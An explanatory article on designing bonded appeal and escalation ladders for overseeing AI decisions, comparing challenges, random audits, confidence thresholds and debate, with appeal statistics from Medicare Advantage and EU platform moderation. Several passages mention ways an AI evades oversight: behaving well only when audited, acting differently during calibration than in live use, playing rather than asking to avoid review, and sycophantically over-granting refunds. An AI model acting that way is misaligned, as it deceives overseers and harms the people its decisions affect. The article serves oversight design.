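# Appeal and escalation ladders for overseeing AI decisions: how to design them and how they fail

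## What an escalation ladder is and where the idea comes from

An escalation ladder is an ordered set of reviewers, each more expensive to use than the last. A decision moves up only when someone challenges it, roughly as in courts of appeal. When an AI system makes the first decision, it takes effect unless a person, a firm or another AI model disputes it and puts something of value at risk. A more reliable reviewer then settles the dispute. Further challenges go to even more reliable reviewers, and the final reviewers are people.

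Escalation ladders are a response to a shortage of reviewers. An AI agent can decide thousands of cases in the time a specialist needs for one, and asking people to approve everything does not restore their control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for AI agents, describes how people with heavy review loads defer to the machine, tire, stop engaging, and eventually approve by reflex. With a fixed number of reviewers, each added case also leaves less attention for the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that compared blanket oversight with sending people only selected cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, selection raised the share of real problems caught by about 15 percent. Monitoring software selected the cases, so the result supports selective review in general but does not show whether challengers select cases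 well.

Skill is scarce as well as time, since the best reviewers, whether human experts or the strongest models, are the fewest and most expensive. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. An escalation ladder addresses the same problem for decisions that a system makes once it is deployed.

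### A disputed refund

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent decide refund requests under a policy that allows returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks for a $180 refund on a suitcase with a broken wheel. The agent refuses because it counts 32 days from 1 March, when the suitcase left the warehouse. But the suitcase reached the customer on 6 March and she wrote on 2 April, 27 days later, so her request was within the limit.

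The agent is the *proposer*, the party whose decision stands unless someone challenges it. It made the refusal at the first *tier*, or level, of the ladder. The shop allows seven days for disputes, a period called the *challenge window*. If nobody disputes the refusal in that time, it reaches *finality*, meaning nobody can dispute it any longer, even if it was wrong.

The customer's own AI assistant compares the refusal with the delivery notice in her inbox and disputes the refusal, which makes the assistant the *challenger*. To open a review, it posts a *bond* of $10, which it loses if the review goes against it. The bond doesn't have to be money. A model in training could stake part of its reward, and a customer who complains often could stake the right to bring further challenges. The bond discourages hopeless challenges while putting little at risk for well-founded ones.

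The dispute goes to the second tier, a larger and more expensive model that reads the policy, the delivery record and a statement from each side. The shop now also argues, as a fallback, that the customer broke the wheel herself. The model finds the counting mistake, rejects the fallback argument and orders the refund. This is a *reversal*, in which a higher tier replaces a lower tier's decision. The assistant gets its $10 back, and the shop pays it a small reward for checking.

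The shop has now lost, and the second tier's order stands unless the shop disputes it within a new window. The shop does so in time, posting a $50 bond and disputing only the part about the wheel. The third tier is a human arbitrator from outside the company. She doesn't need to reread the whole file. She looks at the photographs, agrees with the model and confirms the refund, and the shop forfeits its $50. Her decision is final because there is no higher tier.

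Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a week, challengers dispute 200 of its decisions, and 15 of those disputes reach the arbitrator. At ten minutes each, they take her two and a half hours, while reviewing every request would take nearly 1,700. The saving is worth having only if the 200 disputes include most of the agent's mistakes. Some of the other 9,800 customers received correct decisions, but others may have left a mistake undisputed because they had no assistant, couldn't spare $10 or didn't know the agent had miscounted. The shop can't tell these two groups apart, because neither files a dispute.

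### Three sources of the idea

Courts of appeal are old, but their economic analysis dates largely from the 1990s. The argument most relevant to ladders comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995). People who have just lost a case often know something about whether the court got it wrong. If they decide whether to appeal, the higher court can hear a fraction of cases and still find many of the mistaken judgments. Society may remove errors more cheaply this way than by improving every trial. The argument also explains why legal systems give losing litigants the right to start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to choose which trials to reopen. The same reasoning supports letting the losing side start a review of an AI decision, but only where that side has useful information about the mistake. The suitcase customer had a delivery notice, but a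 job applicant rejected by a screening model may know nothing about how the model ranked her.

Computer scientists arrived at a similar structure while working out how to check calculations run on other people's machines. Someone who sends a long calculation to a remote computer cannot practically repeat it to check the answer. In 2011 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described *refereed delegation*, in which several machines do the same calculation. If their answers differ, a referee with much less computing power can find out which is wrong, provided at least one machine follows the protocol. The machines use *bisection*, repeatedly halving the disputed computation until they differ on a single step, which the referee checks.

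Blockchain designers took up this approach later in the same decade. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and having all of them repeat every calculation takes a lot of computing power. An *optimistic rollup* performs the calculations elsewhere and posts the results to the ledger, where they stand unless someone disputes them in time. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* sets out the dispute rules of one such rollup. Anyone may post a bond and defend the correct result, and every dispute ends within a fixed period, so an attacker cannot win by stalling. Ladders for AI can borrow these rules for bonds and deadlines, but the rules assume that exactly one result is correct. A rollup meets this condition because its computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. AI decisions often don't meet it, since something like a shop's refund policy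 may leave room for two defensible answers.

The third source is AI safety research. In the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called *debate*, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person. Training rewards the model that wins, which encourages each model to expose flaws in the other's case. The judge then has to recognise a flaw that a debater has pointed out, which should be easier than finding it unaided. Buhl and colleagues explain that the debaters typically narrow their dispute to one sub-question after another, and the judge rules only on the last.

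Debate thus gives a weak judge on the ladder a way to settle a hard question. But Irving, Christiano and Amodei meant it for training, and using it to decide live disputes goes beyond that purpose. Even for training, the case for debate is incomplete. Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might argue that a system is safe because it was trained with debate, but they do not think anyone can yet make that argument strongly.

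### What exists in late 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to be running a full bonded ladder for AI oversight, in which an AI system makes proposals, challengers stake something to dispute them, and people have the final say. Most of the components exist separately, and the most heavily used ones serve purposes other than AI oversight.

Arbitrum's dispute protocol is one of the working systems, and The Block reported its release on the live network. Its developer, Offchain Labs, says a single honest validator can protect the system against any number of attackers. The protocol settles disputes about what a computation produced and has no human tier.

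UMA, a protocol on the Ethereum blockchain, settles questions of fact and does let people make the final decision. The betting site Polymarket uses it to determine who won a bet. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond. The outcome stands if nobody disputes it, and disputes can go to a vote among holders of UMA's tokens. More than 1,150 Polymarket markets went to arbitration in roughly the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026). A bonded ladder can therefore handle many ambiguous questions, but these figures don't measure how often the voters are right. Some voters also hold bets in the markets they judge.

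The same protocol has come closest to placing an AI system on the bottom tier. UMA built an experimental proposer, the Optimistic Truth Bot, reasoning that proposing an answer is often straightforward and that human voters should save their effort for harder cases. When Stocktwits published *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%*, the bot was only posting its answers on X. UMA planned to let it propose answers on the blockchain once it had confidence in the bot's accuracy, under the same dispute process as human proposers. The system would then combine AI decisions, a bond and a human top tier, though the decisions would still be about bets.

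Most prototypes aimed at AI agents themselves date from the second half of 2026. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) describes a system in which the company that provides an agent deposits money to back specific promises, such as that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. A user who believes the agent broke a promise posts a bond and files a challenge. The provider then has three days to hand over the agent's activity log, and a verifier program checks it against the promise. If the program finds a violation, or if the log is missing or altered, the user receives a payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the bond goes to the provider.

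The team tested 16 challenges on a live blockchain. In separate benchmark tests, the checks caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. That figure rose to 79.8 percent when the agents recorded approvals and sensitive actions in a structured form, and the false alarm rate was about 7 percent in both cases. The design covers only rules that a program can apply, so it could have caught the refund agent's counting mistake, given the delivery date in the log, but could not have decided who broke the wheel. It is a bonded challenge but not an escalation ladder, because it has a single verifier and no higher level of review.

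*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) comes closer to an escalation ladder. It describes Recourse, a system that pays for damage an agent leaves behind, such as an over-broad deletion in a database. If signed records establish the loss, a claim succeeds unless someone disputes it within a set period. If the evidence is weaker or calls for judgement, the claim goes to arbitration. In a simulated database setting, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account controlled by one company did equally well under the same payout rule, so the gain came from having money set aside and a rule for paying it. The blockchain adds protection against an operator who refuses to pay. Recourse has run only on a public test network. It also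 compensates for an action after the event, whereas a full ladder would replace the decision.

Other designs use bonds to check that an AI model ran correctly. In *EigenAI* (2026), a committee handles a formal dispute by running the model again and comparing the outputs byte by byte. If they differ, the operator forfeits its stake. *TAO* (2025) applies a similar check to neural networks whose arithmetic varies slightly between machines, and it requires deposits from both the proposer and the challenger. Neither check would have helped the suitcase customer, because a correct second run of the shop's agent could have produced the same wrong refusal, and the operator would have kept its stake.

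GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes bonded appeals on a blockchain whose validators consult AI models and whose judgements can vary from one run to the next. The panel of validators grows with each round, up to the full set, and no separate human tier follows. In October 2026 Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the payments company Circle, outlined a scheme that would use both AI and human jurors or arbitrators, along with a staking mechanism, to settle disputes over work done by AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, he did not present it as a service already available.

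Most designs for overseeing agents inside organisations have tiers but no challengers. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), a policy engine decides when an agent's action should go to a person. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a system for healthcare, passes cases upward according to preset rules, the assessed risk and the agents' confidence. The last trigger makes it partly a *confidence-triggered review*, which starts when the deciding system's estimate of its own reliability falls below a set level. In practice, its requests for human help often came with higher agent confidence, so low confidence alone cannot explain them.

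Experiments on AI reviewers also bear on what powers a higher tier should have. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), one model chose among seven actions and a second model reviewed the choice, with no bonds involved. The same recommendation from the reviewer could lead to different outcomes, depending on whether the rules let the reviewer only advise, reject the decision on stated grounds or replace it. When the reviewer could instead keep, replace or escalate a decision, the effects differed sharply between the two models tested.

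## Choosing between challenges, random audits and confidence thresholds

In the refund example, a dispute decided which case went to review. The shop could instead have sent its reviewers a random sample of refusals, which is a *random audit*, or told the agent to escalate any request it was unsure about, which is *confidence-triggered review*. A challenge relies on what the affected people know, and a confidence threshold relies on the model's estimate of its own reliability. A random audit needs neither, but reviewers spend most of their time on decisions that were correct.

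### What the losing side knows

Shavell's 1995 argument works if people who lost by mistake expect more from an appeal than people who lost fairly, and they will as long as the higher court can recognise mistakes. *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (Shavell, 1996) defines the expected gain from an appeal as H if the court was wrong and L if it was right, with H greater than L, and the cost of appealing as c. If c lies between L and H, only the victims of mistakes appeal. If c is below both, every loser appeals, but a fee f can deter those who lost fairly, as long as c + f lies between L and H. If c is above both, a subsidy can lower it into that range.

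If a challenge over the $180 refund succeeds 90 percent of the time after a real mistake and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the expected gains are $162 and $18. If complaining takes $5 worth of the customer's time, everyone who was refused will complain. A $20 fee raises the cost to $25, so only customers with a real grievance will still complain. The same fee would deter every complaint about a $15 refund, so the fee has to scale with the amount in dispute.

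Shavell (2010) applies this reasoning to the choice between types of review. People with a middling case should first ask the higher court whether it will hear them. Those with a strong case should go straight to a full appeal, since the court would probably agree to hear them anyway and screening them would waste effort. The appellant has to make this choice because only the appellant knows how strong the case is.

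Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell lets losers decide whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach trial as given. Schwartz argued that this leaves out ways of improving trials and so overstates what appeals add. Shavell answered that even if only people with good claims sued, and trial judges always found for them, the judges could still get the damages wrong.

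Schwartz's other, more fundamental objection is that the sorting undermines itself. If only victims of mistakes appeal, a rational appeals judge would know before reading the file that the lower court was wrong, and could reverse at once. But if losers expect automatic reversal, those who lost fairly will appeal too, and the sorting fails. Shavell had already suggested that the rules of procedure should forbid judges to draw this inference. Schwartz replied that such a rule is "not subgame perfect". A judge with an appeal in front of her would do better by breaking the rule, so litigants have no reason to expect her to keep it. Shavell's reply is that the teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for the judgment.

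Schwartz is right about judges who are free to use everything they know, but institutions can restrain them, as Shavell argues. The designer of an AI ladder can go further than legal custom by removing any sign of who disputed a case and mixing disputed cases with randomly picked undisputed ones, so that the second tier can't tell which were challenged. A reviewing model's training data should also include undisputed cases, because a model that learns only from challenged decisions, most of them wrong, may learn to reverse by default.

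### How the threat of a challenge changes decisions

Appeals can also prevent mistakes. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator who wants to depart from the correct decision, perhaps because of a bribe or a personal view of justice. The adjudicator chooses d, the amount one litigant must pay the other. The correct amount is d*. Either litigant can appeal at a cost of c to each side, and the higher court always sets the amount to d*. Everyone involved knows c and d*.

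The litigant who receives the money gets d if she accepts the decision and d* − c if she appeals, so she appeals only when d is below d* − c. The litigant who pays the money loses d if he accepts and d* + c if he appeals, so he appeals only when d is above d* + c. Neither appeals a decision between d* − c and d* + c.

The adjudicator can work this out too. Any decision outside the range leads to an appeal and ends at d*, possibly with a penalty for the reversal, so he does better by picking the point he likes best inside the range, and nobody appeals. If the correct payment is $180, an appeal costs $20 and he would like to award $100, he awards $160. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because he never incurs it.

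For a ladder, this means that the cost of a challenge determines how large an error can go uncorrected, and with several levels of appeal that error can grow to the sum of their costs. It also means that a ladder that works perfectly may have no challenges, just like one whose challengers have stopped looking for errors.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The adjudicator has to know the correct decision and depart from it on purpose, whereas the refund agent miscounted. Both sides need the right to appeal, since otherwise nothing restrains the adjudicator from wrongly favouring the only party who can. And everyone must be able to predict the higher court's ruling. If they can't, the adjudicator stays within c of the ruling he *expects*, and Shavell gives an example in which society would be better off with no appeals.

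Shavell suggests that the same mechanism could work outside courts under three conditions. Someone must be able to see what the decision-maker did, be able to report it credibly, and have a motive to do so, usually because the misconduct hurts them. The suitcase customer meets all three. When a lending model wrongly approves a loan, there may be nobody who meets all three, because the borrower is pleased and the lender may not find out for years.

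### What random audits cost

Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring. A supervisor checks each decision with probability p, at a cost of m per check. If the decision is wrong, the supervisor corrects it and imposes a sanction k on the adjudicator. An adjudicator who departs from d* under this arrangement has no reason to depart by only a little, so he goes all the way to the decision he prefers. Let g be his gain from doing so. He keeps it only if no check takes place, so he makes the correct decision when

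(1 − p) × g < p × k.

If the gain is $80 and the sanction $400, the supervisor has to check slightly more than one decision in six. With a sanction of $4,000, about one in fifty is enough.

Audits that meet this condition produce the correct decision every time, at a cost of pm per decision. Appeals cost nothing in the basic model but leave a small error, which causes a loss to society of e. Appeals are better if pm is greater than e. If the audits are too rare or the sanction is too light, the adjudicator ignores them, and society bears a larger loss, E, on every unaudited decision. Appeals are then better if pm + (1 − p)E is greater than e.

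Appeals are cheaper because a supervisor has to pay to find out what litigants already know. Shavell notes that the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (a different Schwartz) made a similar point in 1984, that the US Congress can police government agencies more cheaply by listening to complaints than by investigating.

The comparison may come out differently for an AI model. There are limits to how severely anyone can punish a judge, but a developer can attach a very large penalty to a mistake during training, and a large penalty k allows a small audit probability p. But reviewers also make mistakes, so a severe penalty can make an agent too cautious. An agent that can recognise an audit may also behave well only when it is being audited.

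Audits also measure how often undisputed decisions are wrong, which challenges can't do. If the arbitrator reads a random 200 of the 9,800 undisputed refund decisions and finds six mistakes, then about 3 percent of all 9,800 are probably wrong.

### Whether challenges should be free

The cost of an appeal determines how much error remains, so Shavell considers having society pay part of it. A subsidy s lowers the litigant's cost to c − s, which narrows the range of decisions that nobody appeals. If the subsidy covers the full cost, the range shrinks to a single point, d*. The adjudicator then chooses d*, and society pays nothing because nobody appeals.

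The argument fails once appeals actually happen. Suppose litigants differ in their costs and the adjudicator doesn't know what a given litigant's costs are. Any departure from d* now carries some risk of an appeal, so he settles somewhere between the correct decision and the one he prefers. Some litigants have low enough costs to appeal, so the penalty for reversal begins to matter. A higher penalty moves his decisions closer to d* and makes appeals rarer.

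Each of these appeals uses resources on both sides, but litigants weigh only their own costs and gains. A customer may reasonably spend $15 to recover $20, which makes the shop spend $15 as well. Together they spend $30 to move $20 from one to the other. A subsidy would encourage more such appeals. Shavell shows that an appeals process with these costs may or may not be worth having, and that subsidising it may do harm.

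An AI ladder is in this second position, because its agents make unintentional mistakes and its challengers vary widely. Paying for every challenge would be hard to justify. It is easier to justify helping particular groups when costs stop them from making well-founded challenges, such as customers who can't afford the $10 bond.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Confidence-triggered review doesn't need anyone outside the system to notice the mistake, which makes it attractive for cases like the job applicant who can't tell how a screening model ranked her. A designer can set the threshold by hand or, in *learned deferral*, train the system to decide which cases to hand over, typically by penalizing it for mistakes and, less heavily, for each handover.

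*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The task was to predict which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is too low, and the system gives no answer if the strongest model's confidence is also too low. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerable risk that the calibration fails, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the judgements the system gives agree with people's at least 1 − α of the time.

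The procedure sets the thresholds using a few hundred cases with known human answers. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the model disagrees with people in the cases that pass. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds α.

Models estimated their own reliability poorly. GPT-4-turbo was overconfident on one benchmark, where its confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to under 10 points by having the model imitate several human annotators and measuring how much the imitations agreed with one another.

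They then tested the whole system on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85 percent agreement with people. It met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 repeated trials and used GPT-4 for less than a fifth of its judgements. When GPT-4 judged every case alone, it agreed with people about 78 percent of the time. The system gave no answer in 37 percent of cases. People also disagreed more among themselves about those cases, which suggests that abstaining was reasonable. But if the refund agent escalated requests at the same rate, people would have to decide about 3,700 a week.

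The guarantee doesn't require the model to be honest or well calibrated. If the model's confidence is uninformative, the system answers less often. But the calibration cases must resemble the live ones. The guarantee held when the team calibrated on answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another. However, none of those answers were written to fool the judge, and a judge that behaved differently during calibration than in live use would void the guarantee.

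The guarantee is also an average. At a target of 85 percent, up to 15 percent of the model's confident judgements may differ from what people would say, and the threshold doesn't send these to anyone for review. The suitcase refusal was probably a mistake of this kind, since the agent had miscounted the days and had no obvious reason for doubt.

### An agent that chooses when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats escalation as a strategic choice by the agent. A fixed, pretrained system proposes an action at each step. The agent then chooses to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, a human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

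Under their first theorem, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in one particular situation, the switch can't harm the human. The theorem assumes that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single function, Φ, tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player alone changes behaviour. It also assumes that the human gains no separate benefit from the agent's asking. The result follows because playing raises Φ by as much as it raises the agent's payoff. The human's payoff changes by that same amount plus a private term, which the second assumption prevents from falling.

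The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. A second theorem then applies. If any safe pair of strategies exists, then in the safe pair that needs the least oversight, neither player can reduce oversight further by changing strategy alone without making the system unsafe.

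With identical rewards, though, the first theorem is almost true by definition, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other. The hard part is giving a real agent those rewards. Overman and Bayati also consider an imperfect match. If the players' payoffs never differ by more than δ, the agent's preference for playing must exceed 2δ to guarantee that the human would prefer it too.

In their main experiment, two language models learned to play the agent and the human on tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the human in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The models coordinated well, but no real person took part, and the training rewards already reflected which situations were risky.

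The human in this game cannot stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer, and they say that safety then depends on the agent submitting to oversight. An agent that wanted to avoid review would play. A challenge covers this gap by letting an outsider start a review that the agent would rather avoid.

### When the overseer owns the challenger

Suppose the shop trains a second model to dispute the agent's refusals instead of waiting for its customers' assistants to do so. The second model earns a reward R if a challenge succeeds and loses a bond B if it fails. If the model estimates the chance of a mistake at q, a challenge has a positive expected payoff when qR > (1 − q)B, or q > B / (B + R). With a $10 bond and a $5 reward, the model should challenge whenever q is above two-thirds.

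The shop could get the same behaviour by setting the threshold at two-thirds. The bond only moves money between the shop's own accounts. If the shop uses the bond in training instead of paying real money, the bond is a penalty for false alarms, like those developers routinely use to train detectors.

A ladder with an in-house challenger is therefore confidence-triggered review in which the confidence comes from a second model. It can still be worth building, because the second model may catch mistakes the first one missed. Since the benefit comes from this second check, the shop should judge the challenger like any other detector, by the mistakes it catches and the false alarms it raises.

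A bond helps when the challenger has private knowledge and interests of its own. The customer had the delivery notice and wanted her $180. The shop couldn't see her estimate of q or tell her when to complain, but a bond gave her a reason not to complain when q was low. An in-house model whose goals had drifted away from its training would also have its own interests, but a bond would restrain it only if it cared about losing the bond.

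### Betting on the verdict

Random audits can produce information about cases that nobody audits, if people bet on what the auditor would decide. *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, applies this to spam. (A DAO is an online organisation that its members run by voting.) Buterin proposes a market for every social media post, in which users bet on whether a moderator would approve it. Apps can hide a post when more money is bet against it than for it. The moderator later judges a small share of posts, perhaps under 0.01 percent, chosen at random or in proportion to the money bet. Bets on those posts pay out, and users get back the money they bet on the others. Since any post might be judged, users have a reason to bet carefully on all of them.

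Buterin recommends this only for clear cases such as scams. On subjective questions, a site needs to know what its community thinks, and the market would show only what people expect the moderator to think. A moderator could also bet on verdicts before giving them. Readers who replied to the proposal pointed out that a correct bet earns money only if someone took the other side. Few people will bet in favour of obvious spam, so users who flag it may earn nothing. One reader built a version close to an escalation ladder. After the betting closes, anyone can dispute the result by staking twice as much as the previous challenger, and after a few rounds the moderator decides.

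*Deep Funding* describes a similar arrangement for dividing money among open-source software projects, with markets on what each project is worth and periodic spot checks. The few human verdicts in such a scheme strongly affect how the money is divided. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, a report on software for collecting those verdicts, describes one juror who rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the development tool Remix. Combined with the other data, that rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. The report also says that busy experts were hard to recruit.

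Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* uses the market idea in training. One model predicts what a person will conclude about a question. A second model looks for the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction, and the first model predicts again. When the predictions stop changing, the developers deploy the first model and discard the second. In theory, the first model's answer is what the person would believe after hearing every persuasive argument. That isn't always the truth, because false arguments can persuade, but Hubinger hopes that cross-examination will expose them. The second model must also consider only its immediate reward, because one that planned ahead could collect more reward by releasing its information in small pieces. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes a version for groups of language-model agents. On a ladder, a predictor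 trained this way would still need spot checks of its live decisions.

### Matching the trigger to the decision

Most ladders will need more than one way to trigger a review. People affected by a decision can't challenge mistakes they don't notice, and a confidence threshold doesn't flag mistakes the model made with high confidence. A random audit can find both kinds, but only in the few cases it samples.

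| Trigger | Suits decisions where | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge by an affected party | the person a mistake hurts can recognise it, show it and afford to dispute it | challengers who keep checking, and a reviewer who ignores the fact of the challenge |
| Random audit | nobody affected would notice or report a mistake, or the designer needs an error rate | enough checks, and a penalty the decision-maker cares about |
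| Confidence threshold | outsiders can't see the mistake, and past cases resemble new ones | confidence that tracks accuracy, and people to take the unanswered cases |
| Agent chooses when to ask | people can't watch every step | an agent that shares the overseer's goals |
| In-house challenger model | a second model makes different mistakes from the first | its measured hits and false alarms, since a bond adds nothing |
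| Betting with spot checks | there are many similar cases with clear answers | people willing to bet on both sides, and a trustworthy final judge |

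## Finding challengers and paying them

A challenge starts when someone examines a decision, recognises a mistake and decides that disputing it is worth the effort. On a ladder for AI decisions, the challenger could be the person affected, a rival AI model, a paid auditor or any member of the public. These challengers have different evidence and incentives, so each misses mistakes that another might catch.

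### What each challenger can see

The person affected, like the suitcase customer, usually knows most about her own case and has the clearest motive to challenge a mistake. But people stay silent when they don't notice the mistake, when it benefits them, when the sum is small, or when complaining is too hard. Regulators have acted to make complaining easier. Meta promised to give Facebook and Instagram users complaint systems that are easy to reach, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

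A rival AI model can cheaply read and compare thousands of files, so it may detect that the refund agent always counts from the shipping date. But it works only from the record, and the delivery notice may not be in it. The model's owner, which might be a consumer group, a competitor or a firm that brings challenges to earn rewards, will run it only while the rewards exceed the computing bill.

A paid auditor can demand files that outsiders never see. Auditors earn their fee whether or not they find mistakes, so audits continue even when mistakes are rare, but auditors have little reason to look hard. If the organization being audited chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to embarrass it.

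Opening challenges to the public brings in people with unexpected knowledge, and no single firm can easily silence all of them. Open challenges work on blockchains because anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But a shop can't publish its refund files, because they contain addresses and purchase histories, and a stranger who sees only a summary will rarely find the error.

### Mistakes that favour the only challenger

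In Shavell's 2006 model, either litigant can appeal, so the range of awards that nobody appeals has both a lower and an upper limit. Shavell also considers the case where only the recipient of the money can appeal. The recipient still appeals an award below d* − c, the correct amount minus the cost of appealing, but nobody appeals a larger award, however large.

If the correct refund is $180 and an appeal costs $20, the customer will dispute any refund below $160 but not one of $400, so appeals don't restrain an adjudicator who wants to favour her. Shavell's examples are decisions on US Social Security benefits, promotions inside a firm, and criminal cases, where ordinarily only the accused can appeal.

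This matters for AI systems because developers often train them on users' ratings, which can teach a model to please users even when that makes it less accurate. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Suppose the online shop is a marketplace where sellers pay for refunds, and an agent trained on buyers' satisfaction scores refunds $180 for a wheel that the buyer broke. If only buyers can dispute decisions, the seller loses the money and no one on the ladder reviews the case.

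The harm can grow over time if the developer uses reversals as training data. Because the reversals correct only refusals and never refunds, the agent learns to grant more and more refunds at the sellers' expense. Meanwhile, the number of disputes falls, so the ladder appears to be working better.

The obvious fix is to let the seller challenge decisions too. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a body that settles disputes with social media platforms and accepts cases about both posts that a platform removed and potentially harmful posts that it left up. When a loss is spread across many people, as when generous refunds raise everyone's prices, no single victim has enough reason to complain, so the designer has to pay somebody to dispute the generous decisions.

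### How often people challenge denials of medical care

The US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans to insure people on Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, or 7.7 percent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

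That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, leaving about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If one in ten of those was wrong, they include about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the appeals corrected. Patients had no reason to dispute the 48.7 million full approvals.

A high reversal rate has two possible explanations. People may appeal only when they are sure of winning, in which case the unappealed denials are mostly correct. Or wrong denials may be common whether or not people appeal, and appeals correct only a few of them. The trend gives some support to the second. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed denials each year. If the people who previously didn't appeal had weak cases, the reversal rate should have dropped as more of them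 appealed. KFF cautions that some first requests may have lacked documents, so a reversal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the file it had.

Rates also differ by type of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. For long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

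The newest figures, for 2025, cover only the largest insurers. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of appealed denials. They did not have to publish how many appeals they received. In two other insurance markets, the reversal rates were 47 and 43 percent. The Medicare Advantage rate may be higher because those insurers must send any denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, which could make them more careful at the first appeal.

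Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of these denials an AI system made. Olsen (2025) reported in *Top Democrat questions Medicare Advantage insurers on AI claims denials* that Senator Richard Blumenthal complained in letters to three large insurers that regulators and the public have little information about this. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* explains that AI can help make coverage decisions, often with no person involved, although many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. In a 2025 survey of 93 health insurers by NAIC, the association of US insurance commissioners, 84 percent used AI in some form. The survey covered other kinds of health plan, so it doesn't show how many Medicare Advantage denials AI made.

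### How often people challenge platform moderation

Social media moderation more closely resembles AI decision-making. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform for free and then take the dispute to an outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions since the law began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal website's tally of the platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2 percent for TikTok and 9.6 percent for YouTube.

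Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. They filed 14,989 such disputes in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision. The European Commission reports that platforms lost 52 percent in the first half of 2025, but that figure covers a narrower set of platforms, so the two don't establish a trend.

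Letting people complain for free also attracts bad complaints. In the second half of 2025, YouTube alone imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints. In effect, these users were risking their right to complain again.

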